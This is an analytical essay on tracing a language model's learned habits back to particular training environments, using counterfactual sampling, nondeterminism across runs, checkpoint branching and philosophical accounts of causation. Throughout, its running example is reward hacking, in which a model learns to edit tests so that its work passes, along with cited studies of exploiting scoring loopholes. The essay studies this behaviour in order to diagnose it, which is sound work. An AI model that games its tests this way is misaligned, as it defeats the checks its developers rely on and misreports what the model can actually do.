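OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy condition to the others. That is most likely, but another reward that favored creature words everywhere could also have produced parallel increases.

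Model-written answers also became training data for later models. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. An answer that the Nerdy reward had favored could teach a later model to mention these creatures, even where that reward no longer applied.

If the developer removes the reward before the words spread, neither the rewarded answers nor the supervised examples copied from them are ever produced, but if the developer removes it later, the supervised examples remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward adds one creature word per 1,000 responses in each generation of models, and that reused data pass on 80% of the previous generation's rate. After four generations, the rate is 2.95 per 1,000. If the reward is never used, the rate is zero. If the reward is removed after the second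 generation, the fourth generation's rate is still 1.15. If reused data passed on 120% instead of 80%, the rate would keep growing after the reward was removed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March and launched GPT-5.5 without it. Retiring a personality changes the instructions that ChatGPT receives, not the data on which a model trains. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and OpenAI doesn't state whether that training included the Nerdy reward, so GPT-5.5 isn't a clear case of late removal. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when GPT-5.4 had no Nerdy instructions. This increase shows that the habit no longer depended on the personality, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had removed the reward from GPT-5.5's training.

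OpenAI eventually removed the reward and also filtered out training data containing creature words. Doing both was sensible if the aim was to get rid of the goblins, but we can't tell from a later decline how much each measure contributed. Separating their effects would take one run without the reward but with the inherited data, and another with the reward but with filtered data. Neither run would show how common goblins would have become if the reward had never existed. To find that out, OpenAI would have to go back to a model from before the habit began and train the later generations again without the reward.

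## The cause in one run or the average over many runs

Even after a developer has defined exactly what removing environment A means, two training runs with the same settings can produce models that behave differently. "Did A cause this behavior?" can therefore be a question about the particular run that produced the model, including its chance events, or about whether runs with A show the behavior more often than runs without it. After an incident, people usually want to know about the particular run. Retraining measures how often the behavior appears across runs, so it only partly answers that question.

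### One token and two counterfactuals

To find out what one particular run would have done without A, we have to keep its random draws the same. A single sampled token is $y = f(p, u)$, where $p$ is the list of token probabilities and $u$ is the random noise that the sampler draws. To get the counterfactual token, we keep $u$, replace $p$ with the probabilities the model would have had without A, and apply $f$ again. But many different functions $f$ sample with the right probabilities, and they can give different counterfactual tokens.

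Suppose the next token in a rollout decides whether the model edits the tests, solves the task or asks a question.

| | Edit | Solve | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Without A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The log shows that the model chose "edit". One possible sampler lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in the order edit, solve, ask, and picks the token on which a random number $u$ lands. With this sampler, $u$ was between 0 and 0.2. Without A, "edit" covers only 0 to 0.1, so there is a 50% chance that the model would have edited the tests anyway. If the sampler instead uses the order solve, edit, ask, $u$ was between 0.5 and 0.7. Without A, "solve" covers everything up to 0.7, so the model would certainly have solved the task.

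Both samplers edit the tests 20% of the time with A and 10% without it, and their probabilities also match after any other change to the model, so no number of new training runs could distinguish them. Yet half of the logged edits depended on A under one sampler, and all of them did under the other. A rule that links the outcomes of two models through shared noise is called a coupling, and these two couplings give the lowest and highest possible shares of edits that depended on A. The share is at least half under any coupling, because at most 10 of every 20 edits with A could also happen without it.

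*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which a coupling produces an implausible answer. Four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The observed outcome is outcome 2. If the sampler lists the outcomes in numerical order, the counterfactual outcome is 3, even though the intervention made outcome 3 less likely and didn't change the probability of outcome 2. If the sampler swaps the last two outcomes in the list, the counterfactual outcome is 4.

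To exclude answers like number 3, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. An outcome $i$ may change to $j$ only if the intervention multiplied the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. They prove that the Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws a separate noise value $g_i$ for every outcome and chooses

$$y = \arg\max_i\,(\log p_i + g_i), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

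where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In the four-outcome example, it keeps number 2 with a probability of about 77% and otherwise switches to number 4. For the edited tests it gives 50%.

Stability is a sensible requirement, but Oberst and Sontag point out that no data can distinguish the Gumbel-max model from other mechanisms with the same probabilities. In medicine, their main application, nobody knows how the randomness is generated. Because a model's sampler is software, its developer does know, and could look up the noise and compute a definite answer. But that answer might depend on the order of the tokens in the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with what the model learned from A.

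Single-run counterfactuals can still help people decide what to inspect. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients and used a model of the disease to predict how each patient would have fared under it. About 10% of the patients had died but were predicted to survive under the policy. One of their records showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood glucose was dangerously low, because the model left glucose out. The predicted recovery was wrong, but it led to the record that exposed this flaw. A developer could similarly use counterfactual rollouts to choose which logged rollouts to read.

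### From one token to a whole run

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, apply the Gumbel-max model to whole answers. In one example, the model replies that its favorite color is blue, "the color of the sea". When they change "blue" to "purple" and reuse the noise, the reply continues with the color of lavender. Starting the sampler from the same seed would not be enough, because the partly written answer is now part of the input and the random draws no longer line up with the same tokens, so they save the random-number generator's state at every token. They also warn that common restrictions on sampling, such as drawing only from the most probable tokens, can break counterfactual stability.

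If the log contains the text but not the noise, one can infer which noise values could have produced the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. They note the general ambiguity that two causal models can agree on the results of every intervention and still define different counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel model mainly by its long use in research on human choice. In their experiments, narrow changes to a model had broad effects even with the noise held fixed. For example, changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated completions.

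The choice of coupling affects whether we conclude that A was a cause. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that the model wrote. In the example, "edit" has a 10% probability without A, but 50% once we know that the log contains "edit". This makes us more likely to conclude that the model would have done the same thing anyway. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely a new text resembles the original. That is useful for writing variations of a student's essay, but an investigator wouldn't want the cause of a behavior to depend on an adjustable setting.

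In a training run, the developer must also choose how to match the noise between the original and counterfactual runs. One option is to match it by task, attempt and token position. But once two answers differ, the 500th token may be in the middle of a calculation in one and in the conclusion of the other. And if removing A adds a task to the curriculum that the original run never used, the log has no noise for that task. Each way of handling these cases defines a different counterfactual run, and the log gives no basis for choosing among them.

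### How far identical runs drift apart

The single-run question also assumes that repeating a run with nothing changed would reproduce it. With ordinary software, it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same prompt to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

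The answers differed even without sampling noise because computers round numbers when they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order depends on how many requests the server processes together. Thinking Machines wrote versions of the GPU programs whose results don't depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. On a smaller model, the new programs took 42 seconds to process a batch of 1,000 requests, up from 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), developers of the SGLang inference software later cut the slowdown to about 34% and, with another project, made entire reinforcement learning runs reproducible.

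Removing rollouts raises the same problem as repeating a run. Without A's rollouts in the batch, ordinary software may compute slightly different probabilities for B's rollouts, even before the model's parameters have changed. Batch-independent programs prevent this. Without such measures, small numerical differences soon spread to the parameters. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in short test runs with the same base model and seed, the losses matched for two steps and diverged from the third.

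Such differences need not affect how well the final model performs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found average scores of 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% over six mathematics benchmarks in three GRPO runs with different seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of up to about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter coding model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. All these runs are rewarded for correct answers, and averaging over many problems hides differences on single ones, so models with similar scores can still have learned different things. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) measured both the success rate of single attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Among three GRPO runs, the one with the lowest success rate, 7.6%, solved the most problems, 47.8%.

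Unwanted behaviors can vary much more between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with loopholes in the scoring and recorded the first step at which at least half the rollouts exploited them. They ran each of eight training recipes with ten seeds. When they split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the median step in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average. This includes one recipe with a difference of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached the threshold. The average over the other seven is about 27%.

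The final strength of a behavior can also differ between runs. Nautiyal measured 100%, 40% and 70% for the planted word under identical settings. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar contrast in supervised fine-tuning of a 35-billion-parameter model. The share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds, while every run always reasoned in the intended language.

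Whether small differences grow or fade therefore depends on what is being measured. The exact text and parameters diverge quickly. Skills that the reward reinforces steadily tend to reach similar levels across runs, but a behavior that starts with a rare event may not. In environment B without A, a group of eight rollouts has about a 0.8% chance of containing a shortcut that the model can learn from. The first such group appears within 14 groups in about 10% of runs and takes more than 287 groups in another 10%. If B supplied only 200 groups, about 20% of runs would never encounter the shortcut. In the others, if the model found the shortcut early, training would have time to amplify it. Identical settings could then produce some models that almost always use the shortcut and others that almost never do.

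### Effects on the distribution of outcomes

Instead of asking what one run would have done, a developer can compare the whole range of outcomes with and without a piece of data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define influence this way. Let $P_D$ be the distribution of a measured behavior over training runs on dataset $D$. The distributional influence of example $z$ is then

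$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_D,\; P_{D\setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is any chosen measure of how two distributions differ. It could be the difference between their means or between their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main illustration is a small regression problem. They trained many models on the same points and compared the predictions at one test input. Removing point 30 shifted the average prediction the most. Removing point 31 shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, and it was the most influential point by Wasserstein distance. A method based only on averages would have ranked it too low. In another test, on handwritten digits, they used influence functions to predict which examples'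 removal would make the results of different runs more alike. Retraining confirmed the prediction, and these weren't the examples that most affected the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that a low correlation with retraining doesn't prove influence functions wrong, because randomness between runs can hide the effect of removing one example. All their experiments used small supervised models with fixed data. For reinforcement learning, $P_{D\setminus z}$ would become the distribution over runs without A, in which each changed model generates its own rollouts. The definition carries over easily and needs no coupling. However, the approximations they tested would leave out the effect of new rollouts.

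An average over runs can hide a behavior that appears fully in some runs and not at all in others. Suppose that with A, 40% of runs produce a model that always edits tests and 60% produce one that never does. Without A, every run produces a model that edits tests 40% of the time. The average rate is 40% in both cases, so A has no effect on it. But removing A reduces the variance of the rate across runs from 0.24 to zero, and the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of rates is 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference matters to a developer who trains and releases a single model.

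Less extreme cases occur in practice. In a supervised experiment in *The Order Is The Message* (2026), five of six seeds learned the general rule within the training budget and the sixth stalled at 20–25% accuracy, so the average accuracy would describe none of the six runs. Some evidence also suggests that data can change how much results vary between runs in reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two supervised datasets used to prepare a model for GRPO. After GRPO, the standard deviation of accuracy over three seeds was 1.08 percentage points with one dataset and 0.19 with the other. With three runs per dataset, a ratio this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the true standard deviations were equal and the scores normally distributed.

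### What certainty costs

Suppose a behavior emerges in 70% of runs with A and 40% of runs without it, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $p_1 = 0.7$, $p_2 = 0.4$ and their average $\bar p = 0.55$, the standard formula for the number of runs in each arm of the comparison is

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 42$$

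The developer needs 84 runs to test one environment. If removing A lowered the rate only from 70% to 60%, each arm would need 356 runs.

Three seeds, a common number in the studies above, can't establish such a difference. Even if the behavior emerged in all three runs with A and in none of the three without it, a split that extreme would occur 10% of the time if A had no effect. Recording how strong the behavior is, instead of only whether it emerged, can help. If the strength varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about 16 runs with A and 16 without it are enough to detect a 30-point change in the average. But the developer would then be testing the average strength, which is a different quantity and has the weakness just described.

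Deng and colleagues used about 5,400 GPU-hours for 110 runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, or about 49 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, 84 runs would take about 4,100 GPU-hours. Doing that many runs is practical for a small model that writes short programs, but not for a frontier model.

Their simulator, SimHack, may be a shortcut. It learns from a few real runs how a reward for one kind of answer changes the frequency of correct and cheating answers on other tasks, and then simulates new runs. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, which was more accurate than estimating it from five real runs of the larger model. But the eight recipes in this test differed in task order, attempts per task and learning rate, and all used the same pool of tasks, so the test doesn't show how well the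 simulator would predict the effect of deleting an environment.

Using the same seeds in both arms may also reduce the number of runs needed. The choice of coupling is harmless here because it changes how closely paired runs resemble each other without changing the average difference between the arms. If the outcomes of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, measuring that difference with a given precision takes half as many runs as with independent seeds. The reduction may be small in practice because the runs diverge early.

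Even exact rates only partly determine whether A was necessary for the behavior in a single run. Suppose 70 of 100 runs show the behavior with A, and 40 of the same 100 would show it without A. At most 40 of the 70 would have shown it anyway. At least 10 would have, because only 30 runs lack the behavior with A, so the other 10 of the 40 must be among the 70. For a run that shows the behavior, the probability that it would not have done so without A is therefore between 30/70 (43%) and 60/70 (86%). The lower figure is correct if A never prevents the behavior, which the rates can't confirm. The range narrows as the rate without A approaches zero. If no run would show the behavior without A, then A was necessary in every run that does, under any coupling.

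### Branching from a saved checkpoint

A developer who wants an answer closer to the run at hand can restore it from a checkpoint, then train several copies onward with A and several without it. The checkpoint has to include more than the model. *The Order Is The Message* describes software that saves and restores the model, the optimizer's internal state and the random-number generator, so that a run can resume exactly. Reinforcement learning may also require the curriculum's scores and any reward model that changes during training. After restoring the run, the developer gives each copy a different seed, since exact copies would only repeat the original run.

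Branching keeps everything that happened before the checkpoint and averages over what happens afterwards. It therefore measures how much further training on A changes the chance of the behavior, given the model at that checkpoint. This is close to Rege's recollection effect, except that branching removes a whole environment from that point on instead of one occurrence. The original run is one possible continuation with A, and the developer doesn't need a coupling to decide which continuation without A corresponds to it.

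Branching a run without removing anything can show when the behavior became likely in that run. Suppose a run of 1,000 steps ended with the behavior. If the developer restarts it with new random numbers, the behavior appears in 40% of continuations from the beginning, 45% from step 200 and 95% from step 400. Something between steps 200 and 400 nearly settled the outcome, which could have been A or a lucky discovery in B. To test A, the developer branches from step 200 again and finds the behavior in 45% of continuations with A and 5% without it. By the formula above, detecting this difference takes about 18 continuations per arm. Each covers 80% of the training, so together they take about as much compute as 29 full runs. By the earlier counting argument, A was necessary in at least 89% of the continuations with A that showed the behavior.

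*WinDOM* (2026) is a real example of branching, though it didn't test removing data. It trained a small model to find items on a computer screen, starting three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order and the sampling of answers. The final accuracies differed by only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on three tests. However, the checkpoint came from supervised training, and runs tend to agree on measures like accuracy, so the result doesn't show that branches would agree on a rare behavior.

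Branching also misses any effect A had before the checkpoint, and that effect may be hard to undo. *WinDOM* reports that a model which entered GRPO after too much supervised training did not recover with more GRPO steps. Branching from an earlier checkpoint lets the developer measure more of A's effect, but preserves less of the particular history the developer wanted to explain.

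## When another environment would have taught the same behavior

Most of the comparisons so far treat A as a cause of the behavior if the behavior would have been weaker without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It can fail when another environment, called a backup cause, would have taught the behavior if A had been absent. Removing A may then change almost nothing, even if the model learned the behavior entirely from A.

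### A backup that the log barely shows

Suppose an untrained model uses a shortcut, such as editing the tests, in 2% of its attempts. The trainer starts with environment A, whose scorer accepts the shortcut, and by the end of A the model uses it 99% of the time. The trainer then moves to environment B, which also accepts the shortcut and whose tasks are too hard for the model to solve honestly. At a shortcut rate of 99%, only about 8% of B's groups of eight attempts have the mixed rewards that GRPO requires. In almost all the other groups, every attempt uses the shortcut.

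Without A, the model would start B with a shortcut rate of 2%. At first, about 15% of the groups would be mixed, nearly twice as many as with A, and that share would grow as the model learned the shortcut. The table assumes that B supplies 1,000 groups, that each mixed group adds 0.02 to the log-odds of the shortcut, and that the number of mixed groups is the average for each shortcut rate.

| Run | Mixed groups in B | Final shortcut rate |
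|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 99.6% |
| Without A, B's rollouts collected again | 406 | 98.6% |
| Without A, B's log replayed | 47 | 5.0% |
| Without B | none | 99.0% |
| Without A or B | none | 2.0% |

Under recollection, removing A alone lowers the final rate by 1 point and removing B alone lowers it by 0.6 points, but removing both lowers it by 97.6 points. Someone who measured each environment's leave-one-out effect would conclude that neither mattered. Chance hardly affects this result, because a model that enters B at 2% has about a 0.03% probability of meeting no mixed group among the first 50.

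The log gives little sign that B could have taught the shortcut, since only 47 of its 1,000 groups had any effect on the model. B teaches the shortcut effectively only when A is gone. The one clue in the log is that B's scorer rewarded nearly 8,000 shortcuts. But the log doesn't show how often a model that had never trained on A would try the shortcut in B. If that rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, B's 1,000 groups would raise it only to about 0.12%, and B would not be a backup over that stretch of training. Whether a model would learn the behavior from another source can also depend on the model. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, only two of eight models learned to cheat without the fine-tuning examples.

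### Preemption

Philosophers have long known that the but-for test can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. In *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis (2000) describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it first, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, even though her throw was clearly the cause. Lewis calls her throw a preempting cause and Billy's a preempted backup. He reserves "overdetermination" for cases in which both candidates have an equal claim to be the cause.

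Lewis's earlier theory dealt with some of these cases by looking for a chain, in which the effect depends on an intermediate event and that event depends on the cause. This would work if the developers had canceled B after seeing that the model already passed its tasks. The final habit would then depend on the model's state when B was canceled, and that state would depend on A. But the bottle case has no such chain, because if Suzy's rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. Lewis calls this late cutting, since the effect itself prevents the last steps of the backup process. B is cut off in the same way when it stays in the schedule, because the habit makes its groups uniform.

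Late cutting led Lewis to abandon his original theory, as Jovanović (2025) recounts in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*. In his replacement theory, causation depends on how changes to the cause would affect whether, when and how the effect happens. A heavier rock from Suzy would have changed the way the bottle shattered, while a heavier rock from Billy would have made almost no difference. By this test, too, A is more of a cause than B. Without A, the shortcut rate would pass 50% only after about 430 of B's groups, so A made the habit appear earlier. A also affected which shortcut the model learned. If both scorers accept deleted tests as well as edited ones, the final model would probably delete tests if A's tasks had made deleting easier. The same change to B's tasks would matter much less, because the model starts B with a habit that B already rewards.

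Ned Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, objects that a backup could be good enough to hide even these differences. He imagines that Billy throws a computer-guided rock, programmed to make sure the bottle shatters exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw then makes no difference to the time or manner of the shattering, but it is still the cause. Lewis's test also counts too many things as causes. Lewis acknowledges that a distant planet slightly affects the path of Suzy's rock, and replies that people may ignore such tiny differences. In training, every environment that updates the parameters may slightly affect how the final model edits tests, so a developer would need a cutoff. *Causation, Influence, and Effluence* argues more generally that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. A minority view is that philosophers gave up on the simplest analysis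 too soon, and *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) calls the debate over how to respond to preemption premature.

### Dependence and production

Hall's own solution is that "cause" covers two relations. An effect depends on an event if it would not have happened without that event, which is the but-for test. An event produces an effect if it helps bring the effect about. Suzy's throw produced the shattering and A produced the shortcut habit, although neither effect depended on what produced it.

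Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's examples, Billy is a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy that would otherwise have shot down Suzy's bomber. Her bombing mission depends on what he did, but he may have been hundreds of miles away and had no physical effect on her plane. An environment with harmless tasks could play Billy's role by filling places in the batch that would otherwise go to an environment that penalizes test editing. Retraining without the harmless environment would reduce test editing, but a developer who searched the harmless environment's rollouts for the flaw would find nothing.

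Hall suggests identifying what produced an effect by looking for a matching process in simpler circumstances. Suzy's throw and the flight of her rock closely resemble what would have happened if Billy had stayed at home, and in that case the shattering does depend on her throw. The equivalent test for A is to leave B out and compare training with and without A, which gives shortcut rates of 99% and 2%. This is a good test, but the developer has to know which environment is the backup. Replay doesn't require the developer to know this, because it keeps the data from every later environment as logged.

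Hall calls his analysis of production speculative, and not everyone accepts that production and dependence are separate relations. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes a single underlying causal reality that people talk about at two levels. The developer has the same problem on either view, because retraining without A measures dependence and can miss what A produced.

### Checking a formal definition

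The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that one can check step by step. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives a simpler version, which describes a situation using variables and equations that determine their values.

For an idealized example in which B teaches the shortcut only if A has not, let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the environments are in the training mixture and 0 if they are not. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be 1 if the environment teaches the shortcut, and $h$ be 1 if the final model has the habit. The equations are

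$$t_A = a, \qquad t_B = b\,(1-t_A), \qquad h = \max(t_A, t_B)$$

In the actual run, $a = b = 1$, so $t_A = 1$, $t_B = 0$ and $h = 1$. Halpern's equations for the rocks have the same form, with Billy's throw in place of $b$ and the impact of his rock in place of $t_B$.

The definition has three conditions, which Halpern labels AC1 to AC3. For $a = 1$ to be a cause of $h = 1$, they require the following:

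- **AC1:** Both events actually happened. They did, since $a$ and $h$ are both 1.
- **AC2:** Changing $a$ makes $h$ equal 0 while some set of other variables, possibly empty, stays at its actual values. If we hold nothing fixed, setting $a = 0$ gives $t_B = 1$ and $h = 1$, so A fails the but-for test. But if we hold $t_B$ at its actual value of 0, setting $a = 0$ gives $h = 0$, and the condition is met.
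- **AC3:** No smaller part of the proposed cause would do. This holds because $a = 1$ is a single event.

So A is a cause. B meets AC1, but it fails AC2 because setting $b = 0$ leaves $t_A = 1$ and $h = 1$, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. The pair "$a = 1$ and $b = 1$" meets AC2 but fails AC3, since $a = 1$ is enough by itself. B is therefore neither a cause nor part of one.

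Holding $t_B$ at its actual value amounts to replaying B's log. That log consists of uniform groups, so if we remove A's updates and replay it, the model never learns the shortcut. With the more realistic numbers in the table, B's log contains 47 mixed groups, and replay ends at 5.0% instead of 2%. Like a path-specific effect, this comparison isolates A's effect by excluding the change in B's response.

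Replay misses A's effect when A only makes the shortcut common enough for B to amplify it. In an idealized version, $t_B = ab$ and $h = t_B$, and all the variables are 1 in the actual run. Holding $t_B$ at 1 keeps $h$ at 1 even without A, so replay shows no effect. If nothing is held fixed, removing A makes both $t_B$ and $h$ 0, so recollection does show the effect. The definition counts A as a cause in both examples because AC2 lets us choose what to hold fixed. So a small effect under replay alone, or under recollection alone, is not enough to rule out an environment as a cause.

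Whether replay gives the same result as holding B's contribution fixed also depends on the training algorithm. Suppose the trainer used supervised learning on every successful answer instead of GRPO. B's log would then consist almost entirely of shortcuts to imitate. A model that already used the shortcut 99% of the time would learn little from them, but one that had never trained on A would learn a great deal. Replay would therefore keep B's data the same but greatly increase B's contribution, so it would miss A's role too.

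### When each environment is enough

In a different run, the trainer alternates between A and B from the start, and either environment alone would have taught the shortcut. The shortcut is overdetermined, with $h = \max(a,b)$. If only one environment is removed, the model still learns the shortcut, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the two environments together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

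Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use an older version of the definition to give each candidate a degree of responsibility,

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that candidate. A candidate that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a politician wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. With two environments that are each enough, one has to be removed before the other matters, so each has a degree of 1/2. With ten such environments, each has a degree of 1/10.

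A degree of 1/10 means that nine other changes are needed before removing this environment would make a difference. It doesn't measure how much of the behavior the environment produced. Chockler and Halpern also use the degree to assess whether a system can tolerate faults, since a system is more robust if no single component is critical. An unwanted habit that any one of ten environments is enough to teach is robust in the same way, because it would survive the removal of any nine.

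### Verdicts depend on the model of the situation

In the backup example, A's degree of responsibility depends on how we describe the run. If the description contains only $a$, $b$ and $h$, the degree is 1/2 for both environments. Adding $t_A$ and $t_B$ raises A's degree to 1 and lowers B's to 0. But Chockler and Halpern also consider excluding unreasonable combinations of values. In the rock-throwing example, one might exclude a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, still misses. The equivalent here is a world in which A is absent and B teaches nothing, even though its scorer is flawed. Replay creates this combination. If we exclude it, A's degree falls back to 1/2.

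The choice of variables can also turn overdetermination into preemption. Halpern discusses a forest fire started by both lightning and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough. If the description includes a variable for "the match alone caused the fire", only the lightning counts as a cause. Similarly, if we add a variable for "B alone taught the shortcut" to the alternating run, its equations become identical to those for the backup, and A gets all the credit. Halpern regards this as a feature because the variables reflect what the investigator cares about, but that is a weak defense when two teams are arguing about whose environment was at fault. The teams can settle some of these disputes by checking the log. In the backup example, the log records that B's groups were uniform, which is a good reason to include $t_B$. In the alternating run, it would show that B's groups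 were mixed and did teach the shortcut.

Holding variables at their actual values can also lead to a conclusion that few people would accept. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote counts as a cause of the person's survival, although without it there would have been no poison. A curriculum could produce the same pattern. Suppose A teaches the model to leave tests alone, the resulting progress leads the curriculum to choose the flawed environment B, and A's training prevents the model from learning to edit tests in B. If a developer removes A but keeps the logged list of tasks, the model learns to edit tests, so A appears to have protected it, even though the curriculum would not have chosen B without A.

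Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causation must involve more than the structural equations, and adds a theory of what is normal. This removes some of the strange results, but developers would then have to agree on what counts as normal in a training run.

When a behavior is measured numerically, the definition also needs a threshold. In the table, removing A lowers the final shortcut rate from 99.6% to 98.6%. A passes the but-for test if "having the habit" means using the shortcut in at least 99% of attempts, but not if it means at least 90%.

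### Explanation, repair and blame

Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main philosophical accounts fully reduces causation to something else, though some help distinguish several useful concepts of cause. Which concept a developer needs depends on what they want to do.

The history of the run explains how the model got its habit. A taught the shortcut, which left B little to teach. Replay and B's uniform groups both support this account. B explains why the model still has the habit after retraining without A. Hall similarly distinguishes asking what led up to an event from asking why it happened even though something else was about to prevent it.

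A developer who wants to remove the shortcut needs to know about dependence, meaning what would happen after each possible change, more than which environment taught the shortcut. Hall gives a similar example of a weak player whose team will certainly win if he stays on the bench. If he plays, he might help produce a victory, but he also makes a defeat more likely, so he should stay on the bench if he only wants the team to win. Deleting A leaves a shortcut rate of 98.6%, so B needs attention too.

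This is a strong objection to spending much effort on the history, but the history is still useful because it identifies a specific shortcut. The developer can submit a rollout that uses the shortcut to the other environments' scorers and see which accept it, which finds possible backups without retraining. Knowing that A taught the shortcut also suggests repairing A instead of deleting it. If a repaired A penalized the shortcut and lowered its rate from 2% to 0.1% before B began, B's 1,000 groups would raise the rate only to about 0.12%. Repairing A could then be enough, even though deleting it would achieve almost nothing.

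Blame applies to the people who built or approved the environments, and it depends on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

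B's developers could be in a similar position. Suppose they knew that their scorer accepted edited tests, and thought there was a 50% chance that another environment would teach the shortcut first. B's degree of responsibility would be 0 if that happened and 1 otherwise, so their degree of blame is 0.5, even though B turned out to teach almost nothing. Chockler and Halpern add that what people should have known may matter more than what they did know. They also acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral blame.

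A's developers can't excuse themselves by pointing out that B would have taught the shortcut anyway. Lewis discusses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's case of a neuroscientist who is ready to take control of a man's brain if he doesn't behave as she wants. He behaves that way on his own, so she never intervenes. Lewis concludes that the man is still responsible for what he did, even though he would have behaved the same way in any case.
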